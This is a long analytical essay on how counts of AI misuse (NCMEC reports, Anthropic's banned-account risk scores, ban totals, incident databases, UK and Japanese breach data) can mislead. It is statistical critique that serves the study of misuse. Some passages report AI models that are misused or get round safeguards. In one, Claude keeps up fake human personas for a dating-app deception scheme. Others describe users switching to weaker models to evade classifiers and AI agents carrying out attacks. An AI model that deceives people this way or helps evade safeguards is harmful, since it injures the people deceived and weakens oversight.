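An OpenAI spokesperson gave WIRED three reasons for the increase: the company had invested late in 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports, it had added more places where users could upload images, and its products had become more popular. Only the growth in popularity has a public figure. That figure is rough because it compares two moments in the summer, while the report counts cover January to June, and because it leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps.

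Any rise in reports that comes from more review capacity is a detection effect. Outsiders can't measure it because OpenAI doesn't list the number of flagged cases staff examined, or the number still awaiting review, alongside its report counts.

Image uploads are harder to classify. Some of the additional cases are new misuse, because uploading files gives users a new way to misuse the service. But uploads also make intentions users already had easier to detect, because fingerprint matching works on files and not on typed requests. Weekly users are a poor measure of exposure here. The number of uploaded images would be better, but OpenAI doesn't publish that either.

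The published figures don't show whether abusive uploads became more common. If OpenAI caught three times as large a share of abusive uploads in 2025, and the average user uploaded twice as many images, these changes would account for the whole 6-fold rise, and the share of uploads that were abusive would be the same as before. If both had risen by only 50%, they would account for a factor of 2.25, and abusive uploads would have become about two and a half times as common.

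The law had also changed, which OpenAI did not list among its three reasons. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement (adults contacting children for sexual purposes) and raised the fines for knowingly failing to report. Trafficking reports from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which gives these figures, attributes the rise to the new duty and calls the higher number more realistic. OpenAI already had to report abuse images, so the new duty probably had a smaller effect on its count. The higher fines could still have made it more willing to report doubtful cases.

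### From 2025 to 2026

The next rise is easier to interpret because a change in bundling can't explain it: reports and items both grew by 69%. Reports per user went up only if the number of users grew by less than 69%.

ChatGPT's user base probably grew faster than the number of reports. OpenAI announced 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. On those figures, reports per million weekly users fell by a quarter, from 188 to 141. But ChatGPT was growing so fast in early 2025 that the size of the fall depends on the starting month. Using OpenAI's figure of 500 million for the end of March 2025, the fall is only 6%.

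We would expect a flat or falling rate of reports per user if review had mostly caught up by early 2025. Such a rate isn't evidence that users behaved better. OpenAI bans the accounts it reports, and some of the people behind them may have moved to models they can run on their own computers, where no company sees what they do. Others may have learned to avoid the detectors. OpenAI's published totals for 2026 don't separate reports that came from uploads from those that came from requests, so they don't show whether the two changed together.

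### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC also publishes a national count of reports linked to generative AI, which was more misleading. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) reported that these rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The 2025 total was 1.5 million, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which NCMEC said contained no actionable information.

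Amazon's reports were all about images and videos it had collected from the public web to train its models, not about users of its AI products. Before using the files, Amazon compared each one's fingerprint with a database of known abuse material, and it set a very loose threshold for a match so as not to miss anything. An Amazon spokesperson described this process in a Bloomberg investigation, published in Malaysia by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), and said that none of the reported material was AI-generated.

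Amazon later had people check the matches. Of 1,098,047 reports, 4,376 were about real abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6%. Amazon says it scanned billions of files, so the scan wrongly flagged only a small share of them. If the total was two billion, about 0.05% were false matches, the same false positive rate as the earlier example classifier. Almost every match was wrong because only about two in a million of those two billion files were abuse material.

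For half a year, most readers could not have known this. The New York Times had published an early version of the count in July 2025 under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. According to Techdirt, the newspaper corrected the story a day later to say that the reports also covered attempts to create material, but that still didn't describe Amazon's reports. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies about their reporting, traces much of the confusion to NCMEC's form. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for new AI-made images, for typed requests and for old photographs found in training data. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed system, but that companies decide how much to tell it. Amazon's reports had included neither the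 file nor its fingerprint.

Excluding Amazon changes the growth rate a great deal, and the result depends on whether one also excludes it from the earlier year. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024.

| Reports linked to generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 67,000 | 1,500,000 | 22-fold |
| Without Amazon's AI division in 2025 only | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6-fold |
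| Without Amazon's AI division in either year | 36,000 | 400,000 | 11-fold |

The last row is the fairer comparison if NCMEC counted all of Amazon's 2024 reports as linked to AI. If it counted none of them, the 6-fold figure is right. Dividing the totals now on NCMEC's website gives 6, because *Generative AI (GAI)* lists "more than 400,000" for 2025 next to the old 67,000 for 2024.

Comparisons that start in 2023 are weaker still. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes one by the child safety institute Childlight, which compares the 400,000 with 4,700 in 2023. But NCMEC did not give companies a way to mark files as AI-generated until October 2023, so for most of that year they had to mention AI in some other way.

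The half-year totals for early 2025 conflict. The New York Times put the total at 485,000 reports, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. That leaves about 30,000 from everybody else, so OpenAI would account for some 70% of the reports from outside Amazon, and its hiring of reviewers could have moved the national trend by itself. Two months later, NCMEC gave a total of 440,419, which is less than Amazon's and OpenAI's reports combined. NCMEC had either revised the data or left some of these reports out of its AI category.

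### The 400,000 reports that remain

When the truth about Amazon came out, some readers swung too far the other way. The head of the CyberTipline had told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. Two months later NCMEC published a breakdown that makes this hard to maintain. Its current version, with every figure a minimum, is:

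| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a request, to try to make such material | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no typed request included | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
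| AI involved, but too little information to know how | 200,000 |

NCMEC adds the second, third and fourth rows to get 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Four fifths of those reports contain no typed request. In some of these cases, the user may have wanted a description of an existing photograph, as some of OpenAI's users did, rather than a new image. That is a serious crime against the child in the photograph, but it doesn't produce more material. Half of all the reports can't be classified.

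NCMEC's labels on individual files are better evidence of how much AI-generated material there is. Between 2023 and 2025 its staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked just over 11,000. A count based on the companies' labels would have missed more than nine tenths of the files, and it would rise sharply if the companies labelled files more diligently, even if the amount of material stayed the same.

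### What the counts are good for

NCMEC warns in the notes to its public data that the numbers show only the level of reporting. They don't measure the prevalence of a crime, the number of abused children, or the amount of exploitation on a particular platform. People still use them for all three, partly because little else exists. In *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report says about child safety* (2025), Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, calls them "one of the few indicators" of the scale of the abuse.

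The counts do measure workload, because somebody has to handle 126,597 reports whether they reflect more offenders or better software. Bad reports take as long to handle as good ones. The Washington Times (2026), covering a Senate inquiry into companies that send too little information, notes that false positives leave investigators chasing bogus leads. NCMEC names 12 companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to locate the offence in more than half of them. The list includes Amazon's AI division, the chatbot maker Character Technologies and Elon Musk's xAI, but not OpenAI. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026, so their count of *usable* reports could rise this year even if they find less.

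Once a company has removed duplicates and mistakes, the counts also give a minimum number of known cases. OpenAI could publish that minimum by listing how many different accounts and files it reported, next to the totals it already gives. If it also published the number of images uploaded and cases reviewed, outsiders could test two of its three explanations.

Other evidence supports the child-safety groups' view that the harm is growing, although the measured growth rates differ widely. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts examine the images themselves, found more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, up 14% on a year earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. NCMEC's AI-linked total rose 64-fold over the same period. The foundation's full-year count of AI-generated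 videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, an increase of 26,385% according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. The percentage is so large because the count started near zero. But a larger review team can't explain the existence of thousands of realistic videos that offenders could not easily have made two years ago.

NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025 as direct victims of AI-generated abuse material. Many were targeted by people they knew. NCMEC doesn't split the figure by year, so the figure can't show a trend, and it leaves out victims who weren't identified.

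## Banned accounts and threat reports

Reports to NCMEC cover only crimes against children. For hacking, fraud and most other misuse, outsiders mainly have the number of accounts a company bans and its descriptions of selected cases. In June 2026 Anthropic published a study that rated how dangerous several hundred banned accounts had been. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1% within a year. The people behind the accounts may have become more dangerous, but a change in which accounts Anthropic studied could also explain the increase.

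### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's threat investigators had found the accounts. The automated safeguards are largely classifiers, several of which can run at once, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

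Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from those banned for cyber misuse, selecting ones with enough detail to classify the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An account that Anthropic bans after a single request for a virus leaves much less to classify than one used for three weeks inside a company's network. The sample is therefore not random, and it probably contains too many persistent users and too few who gave up or got caught early.

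Each account received a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how much the interface can automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's classifiers, and investigators' judgement of actual or possible consequences |

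Security analysts often multiply factors such as threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them to catch cases in which one is missing. An account used to build working malware, but with no known victim, might get 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding these gives 50, while multiplying them would give zero. The score measures how much attention a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

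Guru and colleagues then sorted the accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk. The headline figure includes every account above low risk, so an account that barely reaches medium counts the same as the one behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, which scored 100.

### Chance and selection

Guru and colleagues don't say how many of the accounts fell in each half of the year. If there were 416 in each, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

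√(0.335 × 0.665 / 416 + 0.561 × 0.439 / 416) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The gap of 22.6 points is nearly seven times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 29 points. The assumption of equal halves hardly matters here. With only 100 accounts in the first half, the gap would still be more than four standard errors. Some people also run several accounts, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. But even if the accounts came in groups of four with identical ratings, the gap would be more than three standard errors.

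Sampling error therefore can't explain the rise. A change in selection could, and the odds show how large it would have to be. The odds of a medium-or-higher rating are the number of accounts with such a rating divided by the number of low-risk accounts. They were 33.5 / 66.5 = 0.50 in the first half and 56.1 / 43.9 = 1.28 in the second, about 2.5 times as high. The odds in a sample depend on two things:

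odds in the sample = odds among all malicious accounts × (h / l)

Here h is the chance that an account of medium or higher risk enters the sample, and l is the chance that a low-risk account does. If the odds among all malicious accounts stay the same, a 2.5-fold increase in h / l would produce the whole rise.

Suppose 10,000 accounts use Claude for hacking in each half, and 3,350 of them are of medium or higher risk both times.

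| | All malicious accounts, each half | In the sample, first half | In the sample, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk or higher | 3,350 | 139 (4.2% of them) | 233 (7.0%) |
| Low risk | 6,650 | 277 (4.2%) | 183 (2.8%) |
| Share rated medium or higher | 33.5% | 33.5% | 56% |

Nobody's behaviour changes in this example. In the first half, every account is equally likely to be sampled, while in the second, riskier accounts are 2.5 times as likely to be sampled as the others.

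Selection could produce a factor of 2.5, because Anthropic has to detect an account, investigate it and record enough detail before it enters the study. If the balance shifts by 36% in favour of riskier accounts at each of these three stages, the combined effect is 1.36 × 1.36 × 1.36, or about 2.5. Better classifiers for serious intrusions could cause the first shift, and a decision to focus investigators' time on the worst cases could cause the second. Faster blocking of simple requests could cause the third, because accounts that Anthropic stops early leave too little to classify. Banks have the same problem of selective labels with blocked payments.

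Selection may also explain only part of the rise. If h / l had grown by a factor of 1.5, the true share would have gone from 33.5% to about 46%, still a substantial increase. Selection could even have made the published rise smaller than the true one, for example if an automated detector caught many more clumsy beginners and so lowered the share of risky accounts in the sample. Guru and colleagues don't report the figures needed to tell these cases apart.

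### Changes in the score itself

The scores could also have risen without any change in users' behaviour, because one of the three parts depends on how much the model can help. If a newer version of Claude writes better malware than an older one, the same request may get more points in February 2026 than in April 2025. The danger would really have increased, but because of the model's greater ability.

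Another part uses the output of Anthropic's classifiers. Guru and colleagues don't say whether the same versions scored both halves of the year. If engineers updated a classifier in between and the new version gave higher scores, some accounts would cross the line into medium risk for that reason alone. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about 6 points to every score would produce the entire shift from 33.5% to 56.1%. (Guru and colleagues give the average score, 46.8, but not the spread.)

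Two possible causes of the higher scores look less important. The first is a move towards the coding tool Claude Code, since interfaces that let Claude act automatically get more points. However, 80% of the accounts used that tool, and accounts restricted to chat, to coding tools or to the programming interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The second is a change in how Claude judged each user's technical skill, which also counts towards the score. When Guru and colleagues removed this element and recalculated the scores, the ranking of the 832 accounts barely changed (rank correlation 0.96). But that test covers the whole year, and the ranking could stay mostly the same even if Claude's grading became slightly harsher over time.

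### Whether users asked for different things

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they argue that there was also a real change because users made different requests. More users, including people with little skill, wanted help working inside networks they had already broken into. From the first half to the second, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and its use to send out stolen data automatically rose by 6.2%. Its use to develop attack tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

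This evidence also has the selection problem, because it comes from the same 832 accounts. If Anthropic had become better at finding people who were already inside a network, the sample would contain more of them and fewer people writing phishing emails. The evidence isn't independent of the risk score either, because the score gives more weight to some of these activities.

The changes may also be small enough to be due to chance. If Claude helped to find accounts inside a victim's system 300 times in the first half, an increase of 8.9% means 27 more cases in the second, and two such counts typically differ by about 24 through chance alone. The 8.9% could instead mean percentage points of all accounts, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. But Guru and colleagues recorded 482 different techniques, so some were bound to rise or fall noticeably, and the four they quote are all consistent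 with the same conclusion.

Other results in the study suggest that the requests changed less than the risk ratings. The most common techniques and how often people used them hardly changed over the year. The late stages of an attack made up only 8.7% of all recorded actions, a pattern that Guru and colleagues call stable. The best single marker of a high risk score was moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which 54 accounts did with Claude's help. If each half of the year had the same number of accounts, the second half had 94 more accounts of medium or higher risk than the first. Even if all 54 accounts appeared in the second half, this technique would not explain at least 40 of the extra accounts.

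The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. If investigators had just started keeping fuller records, they should have found more techniques per account. The rise is therefore unlikely to be only a result of fuller records, but better detection or a change in investigators' priorities could still explain it.

A real change in requests is plausible, since Claude became more capable during the year and people could attempt more with it. But we can't tell from the study how much of the 22.6 points came from such a change. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, in one place describes the result more cautiously, as "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

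Anthropic could use data it already has to help check whether selection explains the rise in the share of risky accounts. It could compare only accounts caught by a detector that stayed the same all year, or roughly score every account banned for cyber misuse, including those with too little detail for the full analysis. If the share rose by a similar amount in these groups, selection would be a much weaker explanation.

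The next edition of the study will be harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has used their findings to update its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. If the update works, these users will make up a larger share of the accounts Anthropic catches, even if they have not become more common among its users.

### Why 832 accounts can't show growth

Guru and colleagues also claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations "is growing", but their data can't show this. The sample contains the accounts that Anthropic caught and documented well, so its size depends on how many investigators the company employs and how long they spend on each case. A team twice as large might document twice as many accounts even in a year when hacking declined. The study also reports the *share* of risky accounts in each half, which could rise while the number of malicious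 accounts fell.

The dataset's size can be misleading, as an earlier version shows. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of this data for an annual security report, then added a twelfth month for its own study. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* reports 793 actors in Verizon's version. If both versions used the same rules, the last month added only 39 accounts, down from an average of 72 a month. Investigations take time, and some of the latest cases may not yet have had enough detail to be included, so this drop doesn't show that hacking with Claude nearly halved.

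To support a claim of growth, Anthropic would need to estimate how many malicious cyber accounts there were in each half, including those it missed. Counting all accounts banned for cyber misuse would not require detailed records, but that count would still rise if detection improved.

### Ban totals and appeals

Anthropic publishes the total number of accounts it bans for any reason. The earliest figures in the table come from its *Platform Security* page (2025), and the rest come from later editions of that page, the latest updated in July 2026.

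| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 1,000 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 33 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 36 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 35 | 11% |

Bans fell by 37% in early 2025, then doubled, then rose nearly eightfold. No obvious change in people's behaviour would follow this path. The totals include the 832 accounts in the cyber study, but that number is less than 0.06% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone, so the totals can't confirm or refute the study's results.

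The rise in successful appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, unless its reviewers became more lenient. Some appeals may concern bans from the previous period. If the people who didn't appeal had been banned by mistake as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. Even 1.2 million mistakes would explain only a small part of the increase of almost 10 million bans.

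Throwaway accounts may explain more of the rise in bans. Anthropic describes resellers that give people in unsupported countries access to Claude through thousands of accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards. One operator returned with new identities within days of a ban. Suppose a reseller replaces banned accounts so that it always has 100 running. If each lasts 30 days before Anthropic closes it, the reseller accounts for about 600 bans in half a year. If Anthropic closes each one after 3 days, the number rises to 6,000. Faster enforcement can therefore greatly increase the ban total even when the number of active accounts hasn't changed.

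The networks Anthropic describes in detail are too small to account for its 11.4 million bans. The largest are 5,380 accounts used by the Chinese AI company Moonshot and a pool of nearly 5,000 used by Alibaba. Anthropic also asks some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. It doesn't publish the number of these bans, which could be large, and they are little evidence of what anyone asked Claude to do.

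A breakdown of bans by reason would help a great deal, as Anthropic's child-safety figures show. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, including 12,614 from fingerprint matching and 2,018 from a classifier. In the previous half-year, it reported 5,005 pieces of content. The classifier can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the increase, although reports and pieces of content aren't quite the same unit. Nobody can make a similar calculation for bans.

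### What case studies establish

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports that describe individual operations in detail. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to weapons development. Anthropic acknowledges that these cases aren't typical misuse. OpenAI's series works the same way, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) warns that fragmentary evidence makes it hard to compare even the scams within the report.

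A collection of the most novel cases will usually look more alarming than the one before it. Suppose AI agents carry out most of the work in 5% of hacking cases in both 2025 and 2026. A company that investigates 400 cases a year has 20 of these to choose from in both years. If it publishes ten ordinary cases in the first year and ten automated ones in the second, because automation now seems more newsworthy, readers will see a rise from 0% to 100%. Anthropic observed that AI did much of the work in most of the cyber operations in its September report. This accurately describes the published cases, but it isn't an estimate for hackers in general.

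The number of cases per report is also a poor measure of misuse. OpenAI described seven cases in February 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers one, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two. The number fell because OpenAI switched from long collections to shorter posts. New categories can mislead too. Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research with possible military uses. To the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence from its own platform before, but earlier cases may simply not have been disclosed.

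A single well-documented case can establish that a kind of misuse now exists. Anthropic found a China-based studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 fake personas to talk with at least 25,000 people. No trend data is needed to conclude that romance deception can run on this scale, or that the safeguards failed to stop it, since Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The figures also give a minimum for the number of people affected.

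The reliability of such a minimum depends on its source. Anthropic could count the studio's messages in its own logs, but OpenAI had to estimate the reach of a Cambodian romance scam mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure, and scammers may exaggerate their results to impress a boss.

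Cases can also explain why a count of misuse rose or fell. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. The Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. In OpenAI's February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested the campaign went ahead without it. In all three cases, a chart of misuse on the better-protected service would show an improvement even though the work continued elsewhere.

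Anthropic came closest to a repeatable measurement when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable military potential. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group of users, Anthropic could repeat it every few months with the same institutions and criteria. It would still miss anyone who had learned to hide their affiliation, but a rise from 35 to 70 would be better evidence of a real increase than a longer threat report.

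## Evidence from outside the AI companies

AI companies can count only the misuse they notice on their own services. Police, regulators, journalists and victims see harms such as thefts and leaks, usually without knowing which AI model the attacker used, if any. Their figures have errors too, but often different ones, so they can serve as a check on the companies' counts.

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that misuse has really risen. A company's misuse metric goes up 80% of the time when misuse has really risen, and 30% of the time when it hasn't, because of a new detector or some other drift. If the metric goes up, the probability of a real rise becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If victims' reports to the police have the same error rates and also go up, the probability becomes 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.3²), or 88%. A rise in a third such source would bring it to 95%.

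This works only if the sources' errors are independent. A second source that merely repeats the first adds nothing. A new classifier at an AI company doesn't affect how many people call the police, but a widely reported scandal can lead victims to come forward and the company to assign more investigators, so both counts rise even if misuse doesn't. If such shared causes made both counts rise falsely 21% of the time, instead of the 9% expected from independent errors, the second source would raise the probability of a real rise in misuse only from 73% to 75%.

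### Incident databases

Contributors to the AI Incident Database mostly submit news articles, and editors merge articles about the same event into one incident. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 already exceeded the 2024 total. Reports of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had grown eight-fold since 2022.

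Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and contributors submit only some of that coverage. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, because an article about a scam on Facebook will name Meta but not the tool that made the fake video. Nobody can match those incidents to any one AI company's figures.

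*Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that a different database showed a 26-fold rise in AI incidents between 2012 and 2021, and that better tracking may have contributed to the rise.

Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told Booth that the AI Incident Database lumps self-driving cars together with chatbots, which makes trends hard to see. In January 2026 Mylius and colleagues released a tool that uses a language model to sort the incidents by type and severity of harm, but they have yet to validate it fully. Mylius also worked on a way to interpret incident data using methods from disease surveillance, since published in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

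Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope. If half of all cases pass each filter, 1.6% reach the database. If the share passing each filter rises from 50% to 55%, the number of cases reaching the database rises by 77%, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

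The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection, which held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database had 1,460. Its software gathers clusters of news articles and uses language models to identify which ones describe incidents. Because the software processes the news in four-day windows, it may count an article about a lawsuit as a second incident months after the first. The entries also vary greatly in seriousness. The OECD's *RIZAP Employee Uploads Sensitive Customer Data to External AI Service* (2026) records one employee's mistake and counts the same as a large fraud would.

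Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The growth rate depends almost entirely on what one counts.

| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database, cases of harm as estimated by a language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
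| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
| OECD monitor, separate individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Two entries account for nearly all of the jump in the second row. One covers a study of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The other covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a database that readers might use to check OpenAI includes the company's own figure.

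### Separating harm from use

To avoid relying on raw counts, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precise question: among certain people or systems with a certain opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen per period? The analyst then estimates the harm (H) and the exposure (E) in two periods and compares their growth:

change in harm per use = (H_2 / H_1) / (E_2 / E_1)

The result falls into one of four categories.

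| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Use grows | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use shrinks | Receding | Concentrating |

When the evidence is too weak to support either direction, the answer is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a proper finding because governments can learn from it which data they lack.

Their main example again concerns suicide and self-harm:

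1. They estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimate that about 60% of answers in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

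Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while use tripled, so harm per use fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. This pattern is classed as "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 59%, compared with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable".

The estimate can't show whether suicidal conversations became more common among users, because it applies one figure, published in October 2025, to both years. That figure also cancels out of harm per use, which is therefore just the average share of undesirable answers, 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. These shares come from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. The finding that chatbots became safer per use may well be true, but it isn't independent evidence, because it restates OpenAI's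 test results, weighted by the growth in users.

The method works better for self-driving cars, because crashes are counted independently of the miles driven. American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from industry figures that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per mile fell by about 40%.

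Deliberate misuse is much harder to track, because attackers don't register their attempts and most failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues found no usable trend in AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms. In yearly reports on data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations send data to Verizon.

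They also did not classify investment scams that use deepfakes. Americans sent the FBI about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of consumer fraud complain to a government body or a consumer group. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have grown by half even if the number of victims had stayed the same. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had not given AI its own section before, so there is no earlier figure to compare this with. Victims of a convincing deepfake may also never learn that it was fake.

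### Britain's "marked rise"

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), a November 24 blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that organisations in multiple sectors were reporting incidents. Without a number, nobody can compare the size of a "marked rise" with a company's figures.

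The agency reports that attackers were using specific AI software called "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let AI agents carry out much of an attack, and security testers originally built them for authorised exercises. Artex was attracting the most attention. Identifying the software is better evidence of AI use than the speed of an attack. But once investigators know what to look for, they may also recognise Artex in attacks they would earlier have recorded as ordinary hacking, and the count of AI-assisted attacks would then rise because detection had improved.

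The agency's assessment changed quickly. In September, software makers were fixing security flaws at record rates, but attacks had not yet risen comparably, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. On November 3, experts still had not observed such a rise, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September.

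Investigations take time, so the evidence about September's attacks may not have arrived until November. Attackers may also have switched to AI tools without attacking more often, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total stayed the same. The agency said the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, which fits either explanation. Its November 3 warning of an "unprecedented rise" could have prompted some organisations to report incidents they would otherwise have handled quietly.

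Reports from security companies partly support a real rise in AI misuse. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes companies that were following the same trend. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some companies short of staff blamed AI for the extra work, while others disagreed that AI was the cause. These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they may have a reason to overstate a rise. But a fully booked company's caseload may also understate one, because the company can't take on more cases.

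Even a large real rise in misuse might not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's metrics. The British agency blamed widely available attack frameworks combined with either illegal resellers of model access or cheap open models, which attackers can run where no AI company keeps a log. An accurate ban count can therefore stay flat while attacks increase.

### Japan's 830 reports

Japan's figures give a more precise number of breaches but less information about AI. The table uses data from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks of personal data through unauthorised access.

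| Month of report, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

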